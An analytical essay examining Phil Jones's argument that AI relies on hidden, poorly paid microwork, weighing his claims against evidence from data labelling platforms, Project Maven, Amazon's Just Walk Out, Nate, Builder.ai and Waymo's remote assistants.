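# Phil Jones on the human labour hidden behind claims of AI automation

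## Who Phil Jones is and what he argues

Phil Jones is a researcher at Autonomy, a British think tank that works on the future of employment. He writes about the human labour behind artificial intelligence, and the left-wing publisher Verso published his book *Work Without the Worker: Labour in the Age of Platform Capitalism* in 2021. Most AI today uses machine learning, in which a program picks up patterns from a very large number of examples. Jones argues that poorly paid people prepare those examples and check the results, that companies profit from keeping these workers out of sight, and that much of what the public takes for automation is a new way of hiring.

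When *Work Without the Worker* appeared, Jones was a doctoral researcher at the University of Sussex and wrote for the Guardian and openDemocracy, according to the author note in AudiobooksNow's listing for the book. Excerpts and interviews accompanied the book in the autumn of 2021. The London Review of Books' *Phil Jones* page includes blog posts from 2020 on the long habit of describing unemployment as a disease and from 2021 on Elon Musk's brain implants. He has since become a senior researcher in Autonomy's digital hub, according to the Autonomy Institute's *Phil Jones* profile. No writing by him on AI from after 2022 has turned up. His argument therefore predates the boom that followed ChatGPT, and his examples are mostly image recognition, search ranking and the filtering of social media.

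### How microwork works

Microwork consists of short digital tasks, lasting from a few seconds to about an hour, that companies post online and pay for by the piece. The company or person who posts a task is the requester, and the site that passes it on to a microworker is a microwork platform. Microworkers usually count as self-employed. Much of the work is data labelling, which means marking images, text or sound by hand so that a program can learn from them.

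A car maker that wants its software to recognise pedestrians can film a street and pull still images from the footage, but somebody then has to mark where the people are. Schmidt (2019), in *Crowdsourced Production of AI Training Data*, a study of this trade by a design professor in Dresden, describes two common methods. The worker either draws a box round each object or assigns every pixel to a category such as road or car, which can take one person up to two hours per image. The car maker needs this labour in waves, so it seldom makes sense to employ staff for it. Instead, the company becomes a "requester", ordering the work through a platform. In mid-2018 the American platform Scale charged $1 for nine annotations in one image, on an order of 10,000 images, and $6.40 for labelling every pixel in an image.

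At the other end, a worker at a home computer has opened an account, perhaps passed a test on sample tasks, and is looking for work. The World Bank's *Can Poor, Vulnerable, and Low-Skilled Workers Also Access Digital Jobs?* (2024) describes how the worker then submits the task, the requester judges it, and once it is approved, the platform passes on the payment and keeps a fee. Platforms that specialise in cars do more of this themselves. Their software proposes outlines and directs the worker to doubtful spots, and further rounds of people and programs check the result. The finished image joins many others as training data, and the car's software adjusts itself until its boxes match the human ones. After training, the car maker still pays people to judge the decisions the system made in traffic.

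Amazon Mechanical Turk set the pattern for this kind of site. Jones told the journalist Alex Press in a Jacobin interview, *Microworkers are “Disempowered to a Degree Previously Unseen in Capitalist History”*, that Amazon built it in 2001 for its own programmers, whose algorithms were failing to recognise product listings, and opened it to outside requesters in 2005. It is named after an eighteenth-century device, built by a Hungarian inventor, that seemed to play chess by itself while a human master sat inside. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the service "artificial artificial intelligence". Jones takes the joke literally, since the requester sends a question to a website and gets an answer much as if a program had replied.

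### The thesis

Jones writes as a polemicist, but there is an argument with fairly clear steps under the prose:

1. Machine learning needs data that people have labelled, and people have to go on checking and correcting what it produces.
2. Companies can cut this labour into tiny tasks and buy it by the piece, online, from almost anywhere.
3. The world economy offers too few decent jobs, so a large and growing number of people will accept such tasks on very poor terms.
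4. Companies present the result as the work of autonomous machines, and that talk hides the people who do it.
5. Therefore much of what passes for automation moves work to hidden, badly paid people, and what lies ahead is worse work rather than the end of work.

Jones makes three separate claims. The first, about technology, is that machine learning depends on tasks done by people. The second, about rhetoric, is that talk of autonomous machines hides those tasks, which could be true even if the workers were well paid. The third, about economic history, is that decent jobs are scarce, and this would still be a matter of economic history if nobody had invented machine learning.

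Jones tends to run together the claim that AI needs human labour and the claim that this labour contributes most of the result. In *The Mechanical Turk* (2021), an excerpt from his book, he writes that badly paid tasks, "not algorithms", are primarily what "make our digital lives legible". This goes well beyond the premise that machine learning needs labelled data, since an input can be indispensable without being the main one. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), a report on that country's platform workers, makes the more careful claim that data workers do most of the labour in AI, rather than that they produce most of the result.

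Jones's comments about the future of microworkers are also in tension. He told Jacobin that their real role could be to automate their own jobs away. Yet he told Horgan, in *The hidden exploitation powering artificial intelligence*, that the promise of work disappearing is "nonsense". Both claims can be true if machines keep taking over particular tasks while new ones keep opening up, which is how Schmidt saw the trade in 2018. Jones argues that workers will remain necessary until someone builds a general AI that can carry its intelligence from one context to another. He saw no evidence that anyone ever would, and much of his forecast depends on that judgement.

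### Why people take the work

Jones's economic argument starts in the 1970s. By then, he told Jacobin, industries were producing more than the world would buy. Competition drove companies to cut costs by moving production to regions with lower wages. Factory jobs in countries like the United States and Britain dwindled. The displaced workers went into services, where employment and productivity grow more slowly, so demand for labour weakened.

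The supply of labour was growing at the same time, as communist and formerly colonised countries opened their labour markets. In much of the Global South, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund pressed governments to deregulate and cut spending, which pushed people out of public jobs and farming into informal work. The result is what Marx called a surplus population. Endnotes' *An identical abject subject* quotes his line that a worker belongs to it "when he is only partially employed or wholly unemployed".

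The words "partially employed" matter because Jones does not expect mass unemployment. He takes his reasons from Aaron Benanav, whose *Automation and the Future of Work* came out a year before Jones's book. Benanav (2020) explains in *A Low Demand For Labor* that governments in rich countries cut back unemployment benefits and job protection, and that people without savings take bad jobs because they cannot wait for good ones. A shortage of work then shows up as low pay and insecure contracts. Between 1985 and 2013, the share of workers in non-standard jobs rose from 21 to 34 per cent in France and from 25 to 39 per cent in Germany. Jones calls the lower end of this "subemployment", a region between having a job and having none.

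Benanav disagrees with writers who blame machines for the lack of good jobs. If technology were displacing workers at a growing rate, output per worker should be climbing fast, but The Nation's *Has Labor Become More or Less Powerful Over the Last Two Decades?* sets out his reply that productivity growth has fallen from its post-war peaks. He instead blames worldwide overcapacity in manufacturing, following the historian Robert Brenner. Jones takes the phrase "surplus humanity", meaning people the formal economy has no use for, from Mike Davis, who wrote about the world's slums. Benanav also quotes Davis as saying that humanity has already been sorted into the needed and the unneeded.

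Jones adds the link to AI. A platform can hire someone from this population for a minute and then let them go. He compares microworkers with the people whom the sociologist Jan Breman called "wage hunters and gatherers", who spend their days in cities like Mumbai looking for scraps of income. Cheap labour also affects whether a technology is adopted. Jacobin's *Big Tech’s Algorithms Are Built With Invisible Labor*, a review of the book, quotes his remark that a technology spreads only if it costs less than a workforce. Schmidt likewise found that software could often do a task fairly well already, but crowdworkers were cheaper.

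Some of the best evidence for the mechanism comes from Spare5, the site where the American company Mighty AI found its workers. Two women who had used it for some time, one in Brazil and one in Italy, told Schmidt that their earnings dropped when large numbers of Venezuelans arrived. Pay for some tasks fell from five cents to two. These are only two people, and the platform had recommended most of Schmidt's interviewees, but the drop is what Jones's theory predicts. It is weaker evidence for Jones's history, because a sudden national disaster can supply desperate workers without any fifty-year decline in the demand for labour. The Venezuelans came because their country's economy had collapsed just as car companies began to want labelled images, a timing that Schmidt likened to "a freak coincidence" in an investigation on the Pulitzer Center site.

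### Who does the work, and how many

Jones describes workers at the edges of the world economy, including refugees and prisoners. Rest of World's *Refugees help power machine learning advances at Microsoft, Facebook, and Amazon* (2021), another excerpt from the book, opens in Dadaab, a vast refugee camp in Kenya, where a woman walks to a hut full of computers to label videos and transcribe audio. In the Shatila camp in Lebanon, Syrians work at night to suit firms in other time zones, labelling footage of city streets. The Finnish company Vainu sends prisoners tasks that would otherwise go to Mechanical Turk. The prison authority receives a payment per task, and no public record shows how much of it reaches the inmates.

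It is hard to say how typical these cases are. Jones told DigiLabour, a Brazilian site on digital labour, that there was very little recent information about which camps were involved, partly because the companies had stopped publishing reports. The available figures are small. Humans in the Loop, which recruits refugees and other displaced people, had found work for just over 1,000 of them since 2017. Sama, which trains poor and unemployed people in East Africa, had reached more than 15,000 since 2008. The World Bank reports both figures, which come from the organisations themselves.

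Venezuelans are a much larger group, and Jones claims that in 2018 they labelled more than 75 per cent of the data for self-driving cars. He almost certainly took the figure from Schmidt, but Schmidt was counting workers, not labelled data. Schmidt wrote that Venezuela supplied around 75 per cent of the workforce on the platform Spare5 throughout 2018, and that its share on another, Hive, rose from 55 to 75 per cent during the year. He relied on a web-traffic tool to work out where the workers came from. *Wer den Algorithmus füttert* (2019), a German summary of his study in Böckler Impuls, gives the shares as 75.9 and 76.2 per cent, which would explain Jones's "more than", and its chart describes them as shares of visitors to the sites.

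Visitor figures don't measure how many people were working, let alone how much data they produced, and workers' most common complaint at the time was "Why don't I see any tasks?" The share of Venezuelans also varied between platforms. Scale's worker site, Remotasks, drew 31 per cent of its crowd from the Philippines and another 31 per cent from India, and Playment drew all of its workers from India. The claim as Jones puts it is therefore wrong, though Schmidt's estimate that at least 200,000 Venezuelans were looking for work on Spare5 and Hive alone is still remarkable. A 2025 Rest of World report, *Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive. Now AI is replacing them*, correctly refers to a workforce but extends the 75 per cent figure to Scale, which does not fit Schmidt's figures.

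Jones gives a figure of about 20 million microworkers worldwide and says that no precise count exists. The World Bank has since published much larger figures, first in *Working Without Borders* (Datta, Chen and colleagues, 2023) and then in its note on microwork, though the figures measure different things.

| Estimate | Source | Whom it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 million | Jones, 2021 | People who do microwork |
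| 154 million | Datta and colleagues, 2023 | Registered online gig workers, freelancers included, China left out |
| Up to 435 million | Datta and colleagues, 2023 | Anyone who does online gig work, even as a marginal activity |
| 156.4 million | World Bank, 2024 | The 35.9 per cent of those 435 million who do some microwork |

The fair comparison is between Jones's 20 million and 156.4 million, and much of the gap probably exists because the larger estimate is generous. It is extrapolated from a web survey in 17 countries and includes people who spend under ten hours a week on gig work and earn less than a quarter of their income from it. It also counts liking social media posts and filling in questionnaires as microwork, though neither trains AI. Of the 435 million gig workers, only 132.5 million are "main" gig workers, who work longer hours or earn more of their living this way. If the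 same share of them did microwork, there would be about 48 million microworkers, and probably fewer, since microworkers tend to work short hours. Jones's figure is believable as a count of people who rely on microwork, but it is far too low to cover everyone who has tried it.

He suspected the true number was higher, and pointed to the platforms' own claims of over two million users at Clickworker, a million at Appen and 12 million at Zhubajie in China. But Schmidt's interviewees moved back and forth between sites, so adding up these user totals would count some people more than once.

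The World Bank's survey of over a thousand workers on one large platform also gives a milder picture of them. Most were young, about two-thirds had at least a bachelor's degree, and they typically worked less than ten hours a week. The survey was in English and was itself a task on the platform, so it will have missed many people. The degrees also fit Jones's account, since he writes that many microworkers are educated people cut off from the formal job market. He can also cite an International Labour Organization survey in which 36 per cent of workers regularly worked seven days a week. Still, a surplus population that includes the partly employed covers students topping up an allowance as well as refugees with no other work, and Jones's language of bare survival fits only the refugees.

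The workforce has changed since Jones wrote. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes AI trainers who are laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and graduates with advanced degrees in a harsh job market, as well as people with full-time jobs who do the work in their spare time. Start-ups now pay white-collar workers to teach models their own occupations, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Jones partly anticipated this in an extract printed by Nonprofit Quarterly, where he called microwork an omen of a world in which most work serves, at least in part, to feed machine-learning systems. But the earlier workforce still exists. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), a report from the German development agency GIZ, still refers to millions of data workers, disproportionately in the Global South.

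Newer headcounts are scarce, and the firmest recent figures are about money. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) cites a business estimate that the market for human-made data services was worth $3.77 billion in 2024 and will reach $17.1 billion by 2030, and takes this as a sign that AI is becoming more labour-intensive. That may be true, but spending can multiply without a matching rise in the number of workers, because an hour of a lawyer's time costs far more than an hour of drawing boxes round pedestrians.

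## How companies keep the workers out of sight

The workforce is hard to count partly because the companies that rely on it seldom disclose that they do. In "Grave Work", the fourth chapter of his book, Jones argues that companies hide the workers from the public, the purpose of the work from the workers, and the workers from one another. He treats all three as parts of one deliberate design. There is good evidence that workers often don't know what they are working on, but much less that companies set out to stop them from meeting.

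### Hiding the workers from the public

Concealment starts with the interface, which lets a requester's program post tasks and collect the answers. A worker often appeared only as the string of characters that came with the account, according to FPRI's *Ghost Work in Modi's India* (2019). The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computational social scientist Siddharth Suri, whose 2019 book named this labour "ghost work", had to find workers by posting paid tasks themselves and studying the people who took them.

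Several firms may also stand between a technology company and the worker. Jones gives the example of someone who believes they are working for the site ySense, when ySense is only an agent for Appen, which hosts the tasks for Google. Vendor management systems add another layer by recruiting workers on a client's behalf and supplying them to in-house task sites such as Microsoft's UHRS and Google's Raterhub. Clickworker both hosts tasks for small requesters and finds labour for Microsoft. Google used a vendor management system and non-disclosure agreements, which forbid workers to talk about the job, to hide the people on EWOQ, Raterhub's predecessor. Jones thinks Google did this to protect the secrets of its search ranking.

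Recent research supports this account. Silva's study for the Dutch non-profit SOMO, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries. Amazon appears to use 18, and UHRS still connects to Appen and Clickworker. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which labelling services they had used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on what they make public, lists training data among the subjects they are least open about.

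Yet Silva compiled the list entirely from public material, some of it published by the companies. Amazon even advertises the workers to customers of its cloud business as "an on-demand 24×7 workforce of over 500,000 independent contractors". The people who never hear of the workers are mostly those who use the finished product.

Noopur Raval, who has studied technology workers in South Asia, also objects to terms like "hidden labour" and "ghost workers". Raval (2021), in *Interrupting Invisibility in a Global World*, accepts that "invisible work" has been an important idea for understanding what work is worth. But she asks whose labour becomes invisible and whom talk of invisibility serves, as Avle and Fox put it in *Tech Labor*, introducing her essay. Williams and Miceli (2023), in *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, take from her the further question of what happens once people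 see the workers.

When DigiLabour put Raval's criticism to Jones, he replied that most work under capitalism is hidden, and that microwork is "purposefully opaque". The first point doesn't help him, because being hidden can't set microwork apart if most work is hidden. His case therefore depends on whether companies hide it on purpose. His second point answers Raval better, because he specifies what is hidden from whom. Companies want to use the platforms without the public knowing, he argues, but mostly they want to stop workers from seeing each other, organising and understanding their projects. Even so, some of the public knows about the work. *'Ghostcrafting AI'* (Rahman and Sultana, 2025), based on eight months of fieldwork with 34 platform workers and trainers in Bangladesh, reports that poor communities there often regard this as a prestigious technology job and that the state promotes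 it, so nobody is hiding it there. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) objects that calling data workers "invisible" can undermine their own struggle for recognition.

### Hiding the purpose from the workers

Jones writes that a microworker often knows less about the product than a tailor in Bangladesh, who may not know which company will sell a shirt but knows that it is a shirt and that someone will wear it. The tasks are too small to reveal what they are part of, and requesters have no duty to explain. Jones quotes the sociologists Paola Tubaro, Antonio Casilli and Marion Coville, who met people working on a task called "motocross", in which workers marked roads and tracks in photographs and noted whether the ground was sand or pebbles. They were labelling data for self-driving vehicles, but some thought the task was for a video game and others for a census of racetracks.

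His main example is Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme. Google had agreed to build software that would help Air Force analysts sort thousands of hours of drone video and choose targets. An analyst would be able to click on a building and see the people and vehicles associated with it. The software needed labelled images to do this. Emails obtained by The Intercept (2019) show that in October 2017 Google sent raw images and labelling instructions to CrowdFlower, a microwork platform that later became Figure Eight and then part of Appen. Google's engineers improved the instructions over the following month as the labels came back.

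The workers saw pictures and instructions for identifying what was in them. Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed to The Intercept that they did not know they were working for Google or the military. Customers could choose to identify themselves, he said, but "Most of the time, it's kept anonymous." A former worker on the platform said that people usually got some reason for a task, such as helping machines recognise a product, but not the name of the company that wanted it.

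Jones has the essentials right, but he adds details that the original report does not support. He writes that Google used Figure Eight partly to save money and partly to keep the project private, but The Intercept gives no motive. He also says the workers labelled "CAPTCHA-like images", meaning images like the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, taken from drone footage. The emails concerned satellite images, and the comparison with CAPTCHAs appears in The Verge's summary of the story. Jones also guesses that the footage looked like an innocuous urban scene, though his wording makes clear that this is a guess.

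Later events support Jones better than anything he says about Google's motives. When Google's employees found out about Maven, several resigned, others protested, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Pleskow said he knew of no discontent among Figure Eight's workers. They might not have objected even if they had known about the project, but people who don't know they are helping to choose targets have no chance to refuse.

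Journalists have since found similar cases. In 2024 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that workers in East Africa and South Asia had unknowingly helped to build systems for suppressing dissent in Russia, as GIJN's *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South* recounts. The bureau then investigated Appen. The Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026) describes military contracts worth $17 million that the company won between 2005 and 2020. A Somali refugee in Kenya's Kakuma camp, whom the reporters call Ismail, transcribed short, disconnected recordings for Appen from 2015 to 2018. He and his friends asked each other what the work was about. The reporters could not tie his tasks to any contract, but Appen sold the military a database of Somali telephone conversations with transcripts, so some of its Somali speakers very probably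 worked for the US military without knowing it.

Workers can be kept from knowing the purpose of larger tasks as well as tiny ones. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, describes a project called "Spoofy Doo", for which the Telus platform offered Egyptians $50 to record videos that imitated security-camera footage. Another project wanted photos and videos of people's passports and driving licences, and paid $25 in the United States but $7 in India. Workers who took these jobs knew what they were filming, but not for whom or why. This fits Jones's view that secrecy matters more than the size of the task.

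Sometimes even the job title is misleading. In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) helped five content moderators in Kenya and Nigeria demand their files from two outsourcing companies, Sama and Teleperformance, under European data-protection law. One was told when hired that the job would only involve translation. The job title in the contract was "customer representative", but the work included moderating content and training new staff. Sama gave another worker a job description that never used the words "content moderation" or mentioned traumatic material. The sample is very small, and the five were employees rather than microworkers, but the documents came from the companies themselves.

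### Hiding the workers from one another

Jones writes that microwork platforms give workers no way to message each other or see each other's profiles. Thousands of workers in contact with each other might reveal a secret project, and they might also organise. Non-disclosure agreements also limit what workers can say outside the platform. The two that Tighanimine and colleagues recovered from Sama cover information about employees and anything related to the company's operations. In practice, this includes hours, tasks and performance standards, which workers would need to discuss to form a union. The duty of silence lasts for five years after the job ends, and the company can ask a court to enforce it. Neither of the workers bound by these agreements received a copy when hired, and Sama at first sent one of them a version missing eight of the 17 clauses.

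These agreements also affect workers' private lives. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Data Workers' Inquiry*, an article on a project that publishes data workers' own accounts, describes a woman who reviewed graphic content every day but could not discuss her job even with her psychotherapist. She said she worked for a call centre, and the counselling did not help. *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence* (Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee, 2025) reports that when the labour-rights group Equidem approached data labellers and moderators, 75 out of 105 in Colombia and 68 out of 110 in Kenya declined to speak. Union leaders and organisers blamed the non-disclosure agreements, which probably explain many of the refusals, though some people may not have wanted to talk to a campaign group.

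Such agreements seem less common among freelancers. Of the 34 people Rahman and Sultana interviewed, six had come under pressure to sign one, and clients had offered nine extra money to stay anonymous. Many in this group were designers or web developers, so the figures are only a rough guide to microwork.

The platforms make it harder for workers to find each other, but Jones goes too far when he writes that microworkers have "no fellow workers, only avatars of competitors". Bangladeshi workers learn the trade from each other in WhatsApp groups. Dias reached Brazilians working for Appen by joining the groups where they trade advice, although Appen tells workers in its terms not to discuss confidential information in outside chats. Jones himself told Jacobin about a forum that Mechanical Turk workers had set up.

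### Why companies do it

Jones names four motives for hiding the workers: reputation, secrecy, preventing workers from organising, and a higher company valuation. He quotes no executive or internal document that gives any of these as a reason, so he has to infer them from what companies do.

Secrecy is the best documented of the four, at least as a practice. Figure Eight's customers usually chose to stay anonymous, and Silva found that when Amazon screens labelling firms for its cloud marketplace, it checks whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements. There was no indication that it checks their working conditions. But the secrecy may have little to do with the workers. When Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49 per cent of Scale AI, Google quickly cut its ties with the firm, reportedly so that Meta could not learn about its strategy and data. Rivals could work out what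 a company is building from the images and texts it sends out for labelling, so it would want to keep them secret even if it paid the labellers well.

The idea that platforms hide workers to protect companies' reputations is an inference. Jones told Jacobin that there is a "theory" that Mechanical Turk hides its workers to protect requesters who pass off human work as AI. The revolt at Google over Project Maven makes it plausible that companies fear exposure, but it does not show that they designed the platforms to prevent it.

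Preventing workers from organising was among the main reasons Jones gave DigiLabour for the opacity of microwork, and it is the one that matters most to his politics. The lack of a messaging service is weak evidence of this motive, because platforms also have a technical reason to keep workers apart. Jones describes how platforms often give the same task to many workers and pay only those whose answer agrees with the majority. He regards this as a form of wage theft, and it may well be one, but it is also a check on accuracy that would be useless if the workers could confer. Contracts are better evidence. Silva cites a 2024 report by Intercept Brasil that one platform used by Google made workers waive their right to collective legal action, which has no obvious bearing on the quality of the labels.

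Jones's point about valuation relies on *Difference and Dependence among Digital Workers*, a study of Mechanical Turk by the American scholar Lilly Irani. Irani argues that investors offer better terms to a microwork company if they see it as a technology company rather than a labour company, so its founders gain by hiding the labour. This makes sense, because a software company can take on many more customers without hiring many more people, while a labour company usually can't. Jones gives no figures for how much better the terms are. Recent deals also suggest that investors don't need to be fooled. Meta, Amazon and Nvidia have all invested in Scale AI, whose business is supplying human labour for AI. Irani's argument fits a start-up trying to impress financiers better than it fits a labelling firm that sells shares to the companies that need its workers.

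### What Amazon gets from Mechanical Turk

Jones makes the bolder claim that the real purpose of Mechanical Turk is to supply data to Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business. The site's commission is tiny compared with Amazon's total revenue, so he looks for another reason to keep it running. He points to the *Participation Agreement* that users accept when they register, which allows Amazon to keep the content of tasks and the finished work, and to use them to improve its "machine learning related products and services". A short translation task could help train Amazon Translate, for example.

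The clause permits Amazon to do this, but it does not show how often Amazon does it, let alone that it runs the site for this purpose. Jones also claims that every task sends Amazon a precise record of how the worker carried it out, but the words he quotes cover only what requesters upload and what they get back. He was more careful when he told Jacobin that Amazon "more likely" opened the site to gain data than to earn commission. Amazon may have a simpler reason to keep a barely profitable site, regardless of how it uses the data. Mechanical Turk supplies some of the workers for Augmented AI, a service Amazon has sold since 2020 that lets cloud customers build human checks into their own programs.

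Jones extends the argument to other platforms and speculates that Google gets access to Appen's store of labour data through Raterhub. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenyan data labellers make modern slavery allegations against AI company Appen* reproduces a later statement from Appen that it deletes all data after delivery because the copyright belongs to the customer. Appen also built up a large catalogue of speech and text that it sold to other companies, so the statement cannot be true of everything its workers have produced. But these open sales are not evidence that Google has access to Appen's other data.

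## What the hidden labour shows about the abilities of AI

Jones also treats the hidden labour as evidence about the technology. In the excerpt where he writes that badly paid tasks, "not algorithms", make digital life work, he calls the automated future "more fantasy than reality". A camera seems to spot a face in a crowd by itself and a truck seems to drive itself, he writes, but "the magic of machine learning is the grind of data labelling". Introducing a podcast interview with him, the British magazine Tribune similarly says a supervisor's work "isn't actually automated – it's just outsourced as microwork", though it doesn't attribute the line to anyone.

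These claims conflate two very different kinds of work, operating a machine and helping to train it. A truck that someone in Manila is steering does not drive itself. But a truck may well drive itself even if someone in Caracas drew boxes round pedestrians two years ago, and those boxes help to explain how it learned.

### Training, verification and impersonation

*The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020) offers a better way to sort such cases. These sociologists, who found the "motocross" workers, surveyed 908 people on a French microwork platform and interviewed workers, clients and platform owners. They concluded that microworkers do three kinds of job for AI.

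Some workers prepare training data before a system is in use. They might label images, or record themselves asking about the weather in five different ways to train a voice assistant. Others do verification. One woman spent six months listening to snippets of speech, mostly between three and 15 seconds long, and correcting a virtual assistant's transcriptions. The assistant was already on sale, and her corrections helped engineers to improve it. The third job is impersonation, in which people do the work that a company says its AI does. A student told the researchers about his internship at a start-up that claimed to recommend luxury holidays by analysing customers' social media. The start-up did no machine learning and sent the work to people in Madagascar.

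When people do work that is presented as an AI system's, the claim of automation is false, at least for the share of the work they do. When people verify a system's output, the claim needs qualifying, to a degree that depends on how often they check the output and how often they have to change it. The labour that goes into training a system helps explain where an ability came from, but it is no reason to think the ability is missing.

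A practical test is to ask what would happen if the workers stopped. The holiday start-up would immediately have had nothing to sell. A voice assistant would keep working without its checkers, but it would stop improving and slowly fall behind as people began to use new words and names. Jones told Jacobin that if Facebook's moderators withheld their labour for a couple of weeks, the site would probably have to shut down, and that if Google's raters did the same, its searches would become much less useful. He is more convincing about the moderators, because raters judge how relevant search results are, and without them the results would probably get worse gradually.

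Real services often mix these jobs. The founders of Julie Desk, a French start-up that sold an email assistant for arranging meetings, answered every request by hand for eight months and then used what they had learned to write the software. The software then got about 80 per cent of cases right, but human operators still approved every reply and corrected the errors. As of May 2019, people were making up to a quarter of the calls for Duplex, Google's system for booking restaurant tables by telephone.

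It is hard to say how common outright impersonation is. Tubaro and colleagues cite a 2019 review by the investment firm MMC Ventures, which found evidence of AI in only about 60 per cent of more than 2,800 supposed AI start-ups in Europe. The other 40 per cent were not necessarily hiding people, since a company without AI may be running ordinary software. Impersonation also does not prove that a machine could not do the job, because machine learning needs costly hardware, engineers and data, and a start-up may find it cheaper to pay people, as Jones would expect.

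### Amazon's shops without checkouts

Jones's Guardian article *Big tech's push for automation hides the grim reality of 'microwork'* (2021) began with an Amazon Fresh shop in Hackney, London, where customers pick up their groceries and leave. The shop's system, Just Walk Out, uses cameras and sensors to track what each shopper takes and software to work out the bill. Jones used the shop as an example of the automation that people feared, before turning to microwork. He did not claim that anyone was watching the shoppers.

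*What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* (The Information, 2024) recounts that the site reported in May 2023 that, as of mid-2022, Amazon employed more than 1,000 people in India whose jobs included labelling footage and double-checking some sales. The report drew little attention until April 2024, when Amazon announced that it was removing Just Walk Out from its American grocery shops. Retail Insight Network quotes the figure then reported around the world, about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales in mid-May 2022. Amazon's internal target was between 20 and 50, so the actual rate was at least 14 times the target.

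Many people took this to mean that Amazon had replaced its cashiers with cheaper ones abroad. Vertesi (2024) wrote in *Don't Be Fooled*, "Your automated cashier isn't an AI, just someone in India." Amazon (2024) called such reports untrue. It said its staff label shopping footage to improve the system but don't watch live video to produce receipts, which the algorithms generate automatically.

Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, gave Fortune a fuller account in Del Rey's *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech* (2024). The software assigns a confidence level to each judgement about who took what. If it is too low, a person may check the footage before the customer gets a receipt. Kumar said this happened for a very small percentage of sales, but would not give the number. He said Amazon had also labelled a "significant portion" of early sales in its large shops, but only afterwards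 and to train the algorithms. He thought the figure of 700 in 1,000 "sounds high".

The two sides mostly disagree about which job the reviewers were doing. Vertesi describes impersonation, Amazon describes training, and Kumar admits to some verification as well, so the company's written denial is a little too sweeping. The figure of 700 can't settle the matter without a breakdown of how many reviews took place before the receipt went out. My guess is that most were for training, because a company secretly running a remote checkout would have little reason to set a target of eliminating it. Even so, a system that needed that much help in 2022 was far from the "magic" an Amazon executive compared it to in 2023.

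Amazon is closing the Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh shops where Just Walk Out began, but the system now runs in over 360 places owned by other companies, up from about 140 in April 2024. That growth shows that stadiums and hospitals find the system useful, but it is little evidence of how much the system depends on human reviewers, since Amazon could afford many of them at Indian wages. The system also still needs labelling after a shop opens. An Amazon spokesman told Fortune that changes to the layout and product range of the Fresh shops would have meant significant retraining.

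### Nate and Builder.ai

The American shopping app Nate is a much plainer case of impersonation, if the allegations are true. Its users could supposedly buy something from any online shop with a single tap, and AI would pick the size, fill in the address and pay. In April 2025 prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with defrauding investors, who had put in more than $40 million. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that the app's real automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre typed in the purchases by hand. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that displayed the rate and told staff the rate was a trade secret. He pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not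 guilty to US fraud charges* (2025).

Nate had bought AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, so the allegation is that the company tried to automate the purchases and failed. If true, this is good evidence that Nate's software could not shop online when the company said it could, but it is no evidence of what other companies' software can do several years later.

Former employees of Builder.ai, a British start-up that collapsed in 2025, told the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer that a team of about 15 had built a working code generator on top of OpenAI's and Anthropic's language models. Separately, the company used between 500 and 1,000 outsourced developers in several countries to build apps for its clients. After the collapse, news sites around the world reported that the company's AI, Natasha, had really been 700 engineers in India. The Pragmatic Engineer repeated this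 claim, then withdrew it in *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"* after talking to the former employees. The Financial Times traced the claim to a post on X by a cryptocurrency enthusiast.

The former employees' account is plausible, though they have their own reputations to protect. Builder.ai had advertised Natasha's "network of geeks" since 2021, so its use of human developers was not a secret. The newsletter also points out that by 2024, an engineer told to imitate a code-writing AI within minutes would have used one. The accusation about revenue is better supported, and may amount to fraud, but it doesn't involve people posing as AI. The company reportedly cut its revenue estimate for 2024 from $220 million to about $55 million.

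### Driverless taxis

Waymo, the American robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, is a harder test for Jones's argument because its cars carry passengers every day with nobody at the wheel. Still, when a car's software is uncertain how to proceed, it can request advice from a remote human assistant and can accept or reject that advice. About half of these assistants work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

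Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives enough figures to work out how much help this can be. In February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Each assistant had fewer cars than that on the road, since some are always parked or charging. Keeping 70 assistants on duty at all times provides 11,760 hours of labour a week. Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week, so each ride had less than two minutes of an assistant's time, including any time spent waiting for a question. The cars drove about ten miles per ride, so people could have driven them remotely for at most a small part of the way.

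Waymo says its remote assistance workers don't drive the cars. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some American staff can nonetheless prompt a stopped car to creep forward at two miles an hour, though the company said this had happened only in training. Tesla told Senator Edward Markey's office that its staff can take over a car and drive it at up to ten miles an hour.

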